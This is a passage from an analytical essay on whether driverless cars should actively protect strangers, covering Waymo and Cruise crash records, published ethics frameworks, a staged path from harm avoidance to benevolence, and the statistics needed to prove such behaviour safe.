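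These are company simulations, and real drivers might react differently. They also test a fairly narrow kind of protection. A car that dodges a driver who has run a red light may save that driver's life, but only by avoiding its own collision, much as the fifth rule of RSS requires. Goodall's stopped car, by contrast, would have to accept a collision to protect somebody else.

Waymo's crash comparison could not show the benefit of a car staying in place to shield a pedestrian. Police records usually omit vehicles that made no contact, so Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its own car. In Goodall's crosswalk example, the comparison would omit the pedestrian's death if a Waymo pulled away and the distracted driver killed the pedestrian, but it would include an injury crash if the Waymo stayed and its occupant hurt his neck. The rule makes sense for a fair comparison with police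 data, but a company that judged its software by this figure alone would favor pulling away.

Waymo relies largely on remote staff to get help after a crash. After the collision in Santa Monica, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote assistant called 911 and later told the car to move to the kerb, where it waited for the police. This does not show that the car would summon help for a stranger it drove past, because the car was itself involved in the collision and a person made the call.

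Driverless cars have a less encouraging record with emergency services. In March 2026, a driverless Waymo reportedly blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. In December 2025, according to Lung and Carlson, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked other traffic when a power failure in San Francisco put out the traffic lights. Stopping usually seems safe when a car's software cannot interpret a situation, but it can delay rescuers. Crash reports rarely include such delays, so nobody can use them to calculate how often the delays happen. Engineers could make sure that cars keep out of rescuers' way before designing them to rescue people.

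### The Cruise crash

The clearest example of a safety manoeuvre causing harm involved a car from Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car also hit her, then almost immediately began to pull over with her underneath. It dragged her 20 feet and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

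Cruise's car could have avoided worsening a danger it did not create. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), which draws on an outside investigation that Cruise commissioned, identifies several software failures. The car had several possible ways to avoid hitting the pedestrian, but it did not recognise that a vehicle in the next lane was about to hit her. After the first impact, it lost track of her. When it began to pull over, it had also lost the information that it had just run over something, presumably a person.

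The first of these failures also matters for benevolence. A protective car must forecast other people's collisions, and a car that did so could have started to slow down before she landed in front of it. Some of the extra work that benevolence requires would therefore also help a car do no harm.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) explains that the car pulled over to reach a "Minimal Risk Condition", the state engineers consider safest when a trip cannot continue normally. Pulling over is usually sensible, because a car that blocks a lane may cause another crash, but it is safe only if the space around and under the car is clear. The software had not detected that the woman was under the car, so a manoeuvre meant to make people safer injured her further.

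The earlier condition for protective interventions can be used to calculate how confident the car needed to be that nobody was underneath before pulling over. Suppose, with invented figures on the scale where a death counts as 1, that clearing the lane prevents 0.001 of harm on average, while moving with a person underneath adds 0.5. The car should pull over only if the probability that nobody is there exceeds 0.5 ÷ 0.501, or about 99.8 per cent. A car that has just hit a pedestrian and cannot detect her has no basis for a probability anywhere near that high. It should stay still, turn on its hazard lights and wait for somebody to check underneath.

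*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* reports that the Cruise car moved before the remote assistance team had time to assess the scene, though the team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. Cruise's crisis team did not work out what had happened until early the next morning. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* points out that waiting for remote confirmation would have prevented the dragging. Waiting would not prevent every mistake, since the Waymo at the Austin school bus waited for a person, who gave it the wrong answer.

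The car was pulling over, not trying to rescue anyone, and a company that cared only about the no-harm principle would also want its cars to pull over after a crash. This crash is therefore not a good argument against letting cars do more than avoid collisions. The same risk applies to any manoeuvre that a car starts based on its estimate of what is around it. Protective interventions need particular caution because they happen when people have fallen, swerved or run, which is when sensors are most likely to lose track of them.

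Cruise also did not volunteer to regulators that its car had dragged the woman. The company stopped driverless operations that month. The outside investigation blamed poor leadership and "an 'us versus them' mentality with regulators", among other things. A regulator deciding whether cars should protect strangers would depend on companies to report attempts that go wrong, and Cruise did not fully report even a crash that was already public.

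### Safer cars as a way of doing good

A company can also claim to be benevolent simply because its cars replace more dangerous drivers. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars have already saved at least 841 people from injury. This is the number of injury crashes expected at the human rate minus the number its cars had, assuming that each crash injures at least one person. By this argument, the company protects people from a danger it did not create, even if all its cars would drive away from Goodall's crosswalk.

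The estimate assumes that a person would otherwise have driven every mile that Waymo drove. Some of those miles were empty trips between fares, and some passengers might have taken a bus or stayed at home. If only half the miles replaced human driving, Waymo's own rates imply about 511 human injury crashes avoided and 182 Waymo crashes added, a net reduction of about 330. At 18 per cent, there would be no net reduction. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 per cent to cancel the benefit, but this ignores how much the benefit depends on which journeys its cars replace. Teoh and colleagues also warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the gain.

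The best-known case for introducing self-driving cars early comes from a 2017 model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation. *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares 500 scenarios that vary when the cars arrive, how quickly people adopt them and how quickly they improve. For each scenario, it estimates road deaths over time if the cars are allowed on roads once they are 10, 75 or 90 per cent safer than the average human driver.

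According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives*, the permissive rule saved more lives in nearly all the conditions tested over 15 years, and in all of them over 30. The savings sometimes reached hundreds of thousands of lives.

A hypothetical example shows where such large numbers come from. Suppose human drivers would kill 36,000 people a year, and cars that are 10 per cent safer take over a tenth of the driving. They would save 360 lives a year, so a five-year delay would result in 1,800 more deaths. Now suppose cars improve mainly by driving on public roads, so the delay also postpones by five years the time when cars that are 75 per cent safer do half of all driving. Those cars would save 13,500 lives a year, so the delay could result in up to 67,500 more deaths. Most of the estimated benefit depends on the assumption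 that early use speeds up later improvement.

Later evidence supports part of this case. Waymo's cars appear to have over 75 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, far beyond the 10 per cent threshold, so the dispute over admitting slightly safer cars matters less for them. But the RAND model is about deaths, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues found none in 50 million Waymo miles, but the human rate would predict only about one. These results also cover only Waymo's cars, not those of other companies.

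The evidence that driving on public roads makes the cars safer is weaker. In the IIHS data, Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. But there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the fall could be due to luck or a change in where the cars drove. The school bus recall shows that a company can update a whole fleet at once and still not fix the fault, so experience does not always lead to improvement. Early mistakes can also slow development. Teoh and colleagues recall that two crashes, the Cruise dragging and a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, were enough to damage public confidence and shut down both programmes.

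Jonathan Adkins makes the opposite complaint in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, a statement from GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials. He thinks people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths that human drivers cause. That is a fair criticism of anyone who would ban a much safer car because it sometimes fails, but it is a poor excuse for a fault the company could avoid, because the children at an Austin bus stop gain nothing from the risk of a car driving past, even if the same fleet prevents crashes elsewhere.

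Even a safer car may not be the best way to protect people. Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that there are many better ways to prevent fatal crashes. Waymo answers that society can do both, since private money pays for most of the industry and driverless cars also benefit from safer roads and lower speed limits. That is reasonable as long as cities do not delay those measures while waiting for driverless cars.

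## A staged path from no-harm to benevolence

A company whose cars already crash less often than human drivers still has to decide how they should help strangers and which kinds of help to add first. Introducing every protective intervention at once would not be sensible, because sounding a horn requires much less evidence to justify than using an occupied car to block a speeding one. Researchers have published plans for giving cars ethical rules in stages and for proving that a car follows them. Parts of these plans are useful, but none of them sets out how to get from the no-harm principle to benevolence.

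### Goodall's three phases

In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, Goodall (2014) proposed a three-phase plan, with each phase beginning once the technology was ready. In phase 1, developers, lawyers, engineers and ethicists would openly agree on and write rules to minimise "global damage", starting from ideas that few people dispute, such as that injury is better than death and that vulnerable road users should take priority. If two paths would cause similar injuries, the car would use a numerical measure of safety to choose between them. If the rules conflict or do not cover the situation, the car should "brake and evade".

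In phase 2, a neural network learns from simulations and from recordings of crashes and near-crashes, while people score its possible responses as more or less ethical. Unlike a driver in a real crash, the scorers can take their time. The rules from phase 1 still limit what the network may do. In phase 3, the car explains its decisions in ordinary language, so that engineers can understand a bad decision and correct it. Goodall compares the plan to raising a child, whose parents enforce limits while the child learns to think about right and wrong.

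The phases change how the car makes decisions, but not how much it must do to protect strangers. Phase 1 already has the car minimise total damage, whoever created the danger, so the stopped car in Goodall's example would shield the pedestrian. If it had started in the next lane, it might drive into the distracted driver's path. A company that followed this plan could have its cars minimising total harm before it had shown that they reliably avoid causing harm.

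The order of the phases is also out of date. In 2014 Goodall wrote that the software for phase 2 did not yet exist, but Waymo now drives with a large learned model. A company starting today would have to put written limits around learned behaviour, rather than add learning to written rules. Fixed limits that stay in place through each new phase are still a good idea, and a path to benevolence can use them to protect the no-harm principle.

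### Turning a principle into a safety case

Whichever principle a company adopts, outsiders need a way to check that its cars follow it. Menon and Alexander's *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* adapts the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British law requires companies to make a system's risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs can meet this standard while dividing the risk differently. For example, a more sensitive detector misses fewer people but also brakes more often for objects that aren't there, which can cause other crashes. Choosing between such designs is partly an ethical decision, and engineers have rarely written down their reasons.

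Menon and Alexander want developers to state their ethical principle and then choose a "risk profile", which specifies the risks they will reduce first. They describe ten, including one that prioritises the worst accidents and another that prioritises a particular group. Developers turn the profile into design requirements and collect evidence that the car meets them. For example, if the principle is to avoid harming children, the profile puts risks to children first, and one requirement might be sensors that can distinguish children from adults. The developers must also argue that the principle fits the laws and customs of the place where the car will drive, and keep looking for new behaviour that conflicts with the principle.

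This method does not specify which principle to choose. A company could even write a case for protecting its own reputation, although it would have to defend that motive in the document. If its cars put passengers ahead of pedestrians, Menon and Alexander think the company must tell both groups.

None of the ten profiles distinguishes dangers the car creates from dangers it encounters. The closest lets developers prioritize a particular cause of risk, such as hacking. But Menon and Alexander do not claim that their list is complete, so designers who adopt the benevolence principle could add a profile for reducing the danger that other vehicles pose to pedestrians. The designers would have to specify how much extra risk the car's occupants may bear.

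*A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) builds a broader argument on the principles of medical ethics. Its template, PRAISE, keeps benefit and harm apart at first. Developers list what each affected group will gain, how likely and how important each gain is, and how they will monitor it. They make a separate list of hazards and remaining risks, and another of the ways the system limits people's control over their own lives. After making these lists, the developers and the people affected compare them and ask whether the benefits, risks and limits are fairly distributed. The system is acceptable if nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use it.

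Separate lists make it harder for a company to hide an increased risk to cyclists behind a large total benefit. In their robotaxi example, Porter and colleagues rule out any arrangement in which pedestrians bear risk but gain nothing. However, their list of benefits includes cheaper travel and cleaner air, so a robotaxi could pass the beneficence test without ever helping a stranger in danger.

Porter and colleagues also quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits", which seriously constrains protective interventions. If a car stays at the crosswalk, its occupant faces a real collision, while the benefit to the pedestrian depends on a prediction that engineers may have tested only in simulation. PRAISE also needs testing, because the robotaxi service in the example is imaginary.

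### The five steps

These proposals can be combined into a path that begins with the no-harm principle and adds help in order of what it might cost people. The path is a construction, not an adopted standard:

1. The car causes no crash through its own fault.
2. It avoids crashes that other people's errors would cause, if it can do so without endangering anybody.
3. It gives help that adds no physical risk, such as calling emergency services.
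4. It accepts damage to itself when it is empty.
5. It accepts a small risk to its occupants, up to a public limit.

The no-harm principle stays in force throughout, so no step lets the car run down one person to save another. Each step has its own conditions:

| Step | What the car must be able to do | Evidence | Who authorises it | What sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause no crash | Detect people and keep a safe distance, even after a collision | Crashes sorted by fault, near misses, traffic violations | Vehicle regulator | A repeated fault, such as passing stopped school buses |
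| Avoid others' errors | Predict mistakes and find a clear way out | Replays of real crashes, false alarms in ordinary traffic | Vehicle regulator | Evasive moves that cause other crashes |
| Help without physical risk | Recognise an emergency and report its location | Share of warnings and calls that people needed | Regulator, with the emergency services | False calls that delay real ones |
| Accept damage to an empty car | Confirm that nobody is inside and forecast crashes between other people | Crash tests, simulation, trials in which the car does not act | Owner and regulator | A person inside whom the sensors missed, or needless injuries to other drivers |
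| Accept a capped occupant risk | Estimate occupants' injuries reliably | Results from empty cars, independent checks of the injury estimates | Legislature, or a regulator it empowers | Injuries worse or more frequent than the limit allows |

A car that fails at the first stage has no earlier stage to return to. It would need a human safety driver again, or its company would have to withdraw it from the places and hours where it fails, such as school routes, while the rest of the service continues.

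Goodall thinks a self-driving car should do more than drive without fault, because it can be free of legal liability and still behave unethically. He wants it to protect the people who cause crashes as well as its own occupants. But a car that tries to avoid every error by other drivers will often detect errors that aren't there. In a "flying pass", a driver approaches a stopped queue at high speed and moves into a turning lane at the last moment. From the last car in the queue, this looks exactly like the start of a rear-end collision. Virginia Tech researchers had the same trouble when they fitted ordinary cars with sensors in the early 2000s, and Goodall reports that they had to check video of the drivers' faces for signs of alarm. A self-driving car that took evasive action at every flying pass would make many unnecessary sudden moves, some of them into another driver's path.

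False alarms are less dangerous when the car only makes a call, but they still take up somebody's time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fleet detects 1,000 real emergencies in a year and flags another 10,000 that turn out to be nothing. If a remote worker spends a minute checking each one before calling an ambulance, the checks take about 183 hours, or 11 minutes for each real emergency. That seems well worthwhile, because without the checks the emergency services would receive ten false calls for every real one, and an ambulance sent to a false call cannot help somebody else. "No physical risk" therefore has to include risks to people who are nowhere near the car. It also has to include the risk that a car waiting beside an injured person blocks the ambulance.

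The company may decide to sacrifice its own empty car, but it has no right to sacrifice the distracted driver who runs into it, so a regulator has to approve this step as well. The car must also verify that it is empty, since a passenger may be asleep across the back seat. This step allows the car to hold still but not to drive into another vehicle's path, which the no-harm principle rules out.

Radiation safety provides a model for limiting the risk to occupants. Goodall cites Hansson's observation that it combines three kinds of ethical rule: exposure must be justified, total exposure should be as low as is sensible, and no individual may receive more than a fixed dose. A car could likewise intervene only when justified, choose the gentlest manoeuvre that works, and never exceed a limit on any one occupant's risk. Unlike simple harm minimisation, the fixed limit would protect an occupant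 from being paralysed to save a stranger.

Suppose staying at the crosswalk gives the occupant a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. A limit of 1 in 5,000 for each intervention would let the car stay, while a limit of 1 in 50,000 would make it leave. If the car intervened like this once every 10 million miles, somebody who rode 5,000 miles a year would have a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of being inside when it did, which would raise their yearly risk of death by only 1 in 20 million. An annual limit would not be enough by itself, because a very rare manoeuvre could be almost certain to kill the occupant and still add little to anybody's yearly risk.

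Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, accepts that a duty to act may put passengers at greater risk, because they will sometimes be the least vulnerable people in a crash. It calls for transparency about such decisions but does not propose a figure.

### The stopped car on each step

Goodall's crosswalk case, where a stopped car can shield a pedestrian from a distracted driver, shows what each step would change.

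| Latest step the car has reached | With an occupant | Empty |
|---|---|---|
| Cause no crash | May stay or leave | May stay or leave |
| Avoid others' errors | Leaves | Leaves |
| Help without physical risk | Sounds its horn, then leaves | Sounds its horn, then leaves |
| Accept damage to an empty car | Sounds its horn, then leaves | Sounds its horn and stays |
| Accept a capped occupant risk | Sounds its horn, and stays if the risk is within the limit | Sounds its horn and stays |

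The pedestrian may be worse off once the car learns to avoid other people's errors. A car with no software for dodging would probably stay put and shield him by accident. A car that can dodge will leave, as long as "endangering anybody" refers only to the danger from its own movement. If designers decided that exposing the pedestrian also counts as endangering him, the car would have to stay and take the impact, however great the risk to its occupant.

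A horn could solve much of this problem. At 30 mph the distracted driver covers 44 feet a second, and according to Goodall he needs 40 feet to stop. If the car sounds its horn when he is 100 feet from the pedestrian and he takes one second to react, he stops with 16 feet to spare. If he takes a second and a half, he still hits the pedestrian, but at about 12 mph instead of 30. He might not react at all, but designers who program a car to dodge should still program it to sound its horn at the same time.

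### The evidence problem

Some of these steps would take decades to prove by driving alone. Suppose a car has fatal crashes at a true rate of r per mile. The chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that an event-free record leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

To show that the rate is below 1 per 100 million miles, a company therefore needs about 300 million miles without an event. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* uses the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need about 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo's fleet is much larger, but its 271.3 million driverless miles fall short of both totals.

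The calculation works only if no events occur. After one event, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the company needs about 470 million miles to make the same claim. Measuring the rate takes even more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would take about 8.8 billion miles to estimate a rate of 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent. In his 2014 plan, Goodall also mentions 300 million miles without a fatal crash, but he calculates the figure differently, using 99 per cent confidence and a human rate of one involvement in a fatal crash every 65 million miles.

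Other evidence can reduce the test driving needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a Bayesian method that starts from what engineers already have reason to believe about the car. In its example, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. But the lower figure is only as reliable as the earlier evidence. Years of data on how well a car keeps its distance would reveal little about whether it can judge when to shield a pedestrian.

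Protective interventions are also much rarer than ordinary driving decisions. If a car got a chance to shield somebody once every 10 million miles, a fleet would have 30 chances in 300 million miles. Even if all 30 went well, the same rule would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/30, or 10 per cent. Few people would accept a safety manoeuvre that might go wrong one time in ten. To show a failure rate below 1 per cent, the company would need 300 interventions without a failure, which would take about 3 billion miles.

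Simulation can supply the missing cases. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) simulates situations that led to crashes to test what would happen if a self-driving car were there or made a different decision. Engineers can use this method to repeat a rare emergency thousands of times at different speeds and distances.

They also need simulation because, as *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out, real driving records only one outcome per episode, so the result of a different action is never available. The researchers ran the same simulated world three times. In the first run, the car took its original action and a dangerous event occurred. In the second, the car acted differently and everything else stayed the same. In the third, the car acted as in the second run, but the event never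 happened.

This design would suit the crosswalk. In the first run, the car would leave and the driver would hit the pedestrian. In the second, the car would stay and take the impact. In the third, the car would stay but the driver would brake in time, so engineers could measure the downside of a false alarm. But the other vehicles in both of these simulations follow fixed paths, so a simulated driver wouldn't react to a horn, and the simulation would underestimate how much a warning helps.

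Trials on real roads could fill part of this gap without putting anyone at extra risk. The car would run its protective intervention software in ordinary traffic and record what it would have done, but would not act. According to Kalra and Paddock, companies already do something similar after a human test driver takes over, analysing the incident to assess what the car would have done without the driver. In the proposed trials, engineers would check whether each danger was real, counting an alarm as false if the approaching driver braked comfortably.

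Silent trials measure false alarms particularly well. If a fleet drove 30 million miles without a false alarm, the true rate would probably be below one every 10 million miles. If real chances to help also came once every 10 million miles, and the car missed few of them, at least about half of its alarms would be real. Silent trials cannot show whether an intervention would have worked or how other drivers would have reacted. To find out, engineers would need to test on tracks with dummies and then on a few carefully chosen streets.

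The idea of a car detecting a person in danger and only recording it is uncomfortable. The company can reduce this discomfort by withholding only the risky manoeuvre and still letting the car sound its horn and call for help. The engineers would then need to allow for the horn's effect when they judge what would have happened.

### Objections to the order

A car that can call an ambulance today should not have to prove first that it never causes a crash. Anyone who cares about the child in Singer's pond will object to that delay, and the path should change to avoid it. To call for help, a car must recognise and locate an emergency, but it doesn't have to drive flawlessly. A company could switch on calls, horns and hazard lights from the start, provided that it keeps false alarms under control. Interventions that put the car in somebody else's collision still have to wait, because they use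 the same perception and prediction that the car needs to avoid its own crashes.

A related worry is that no company will ever finish the first step. Any car can break down, and even one with perfect sensors can end up in a situation where every possible movement leads to a collision. So a company that did not want to help strangers could keep saying that its basic driving needed more work.

The standard should be one that a company can meet. Menon and Alexander point out that no car can be "100% ethical", so developers should read the claims in an ethical safety case as applying only as far as is reasonably practicable. A regulator could require that a car cause fewer injury crashes than careful and competent drivers do, and that the company leave no known, repeated fault unfixed. Once a car met both conditions, the company could no longer use imperfection as an excuse. The regulator should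 also not let a company cite the people its cars have rescued as an excuse for the people they have hit. The separate lists in PRAISE would help with this.

The hardest objection is about who gets to decide. Menon and Alexander note that developers of self-driving cars make risky decisions without facing the risk themselves. An engineer can easily accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death on a passenger's behalf.

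In *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, Himmelreich (2020) explains why better moral reasoning would not solve this problem. He starts with the ordinary question of whether self-driving cars should turn left across oncoming traffic. Going around the block is safer but slower. One left turn adds very little risk, but a whole fleet's turns cause a significant number of injuries. Philosophers can't settle the question by applying a moral theory, because people reasonably disagree about which theory is right. Social scientists can't settle it by measuring what people prefer, because some preferences are unfair and a majority is not always entitled to force its choice on everyone else.

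Himmelreich therefore treats these as political questions, which involve respect for disagreement, individual freedom and legitimate authority. In his example, even if everybody agreed that eating meat was wrong, a private company might still have no authority to regulate it. Similarly, even if everybody agreed that a passenger ought to accept a sore neck to save a pedestrian's life, it would not follow that Waymo may impose one.

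This is a strong argument against letting companies set the limit on occupants' risk, but it does not support leaving the limit at zero. A company whose cars always drive away is also making a decision about somebody's safety, and the pedestrian has had even less say in it than the passenger. Himmelreich proposes making such decisions more democratic through regulation, participation by the people affected or public deliberation. Porter and colleagues add that trustworthy regulators may consent on behalf of people who cannot practicably be asked. A legislature could set the limit itself or authorize a regulator to do so after public hearings. The German act, the American federal rules and Britain's draft principles contain no such limit, so a company taking the last step now would have to choose its own.

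Himmelreich also suggests letting passengers set some of the driving parameters. This would respect their freedom, but a passenger who could turn protection off would also be choosing for pedestrians. It would be fairer to let adults who ride alone accept more risk than the public limit requires, but not less. The surveys in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* were about certain death, so a legislature that proposed a limit of 1 in 5,000 would have to find out separately whether people accept that limit.

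### Dates or actions

A government could set a date for each step, for example by requiring empty cars to shield pedestrians starting in 2030. Companies would know what to prepare for, and none could put off benevolence forever.

But a fixed date would apply regardless of what each company's cars can do. On that day, one company's detector might raise a false alarm every 10 million miles and another's every 10,000 miles. Both companies' cars would have to start intervening, and the second company's would stop for no reason in front of other drivers a thousand times more often. Before that day, a company with an excellent detector might have to wait years for permission to use it.

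Staging actions by their potential harm and the certainty of their results avoids this, since a company could let its cars use the horn on weaker evidence than it would need to let them take an impact. The regulator could also permit an action only in one kind of place. It might let cars hold their position on streets with a 20 mph limit, where collisions are mild and engineers have plenty of data, but not on highways. If the evidence proved wrong, the regulator could withdraw permission for that action and still allow the horn and emergency calls.

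A weakness of this approach is that a company can avoid an action indefinitely by never collecting the evidence for it. A regulator could still base the start of each action on evidence, but require every company to run silent trials and publish the results by a fixed date. A company whose results were good enough would then have to start protecting people or explain publicly why it had not.
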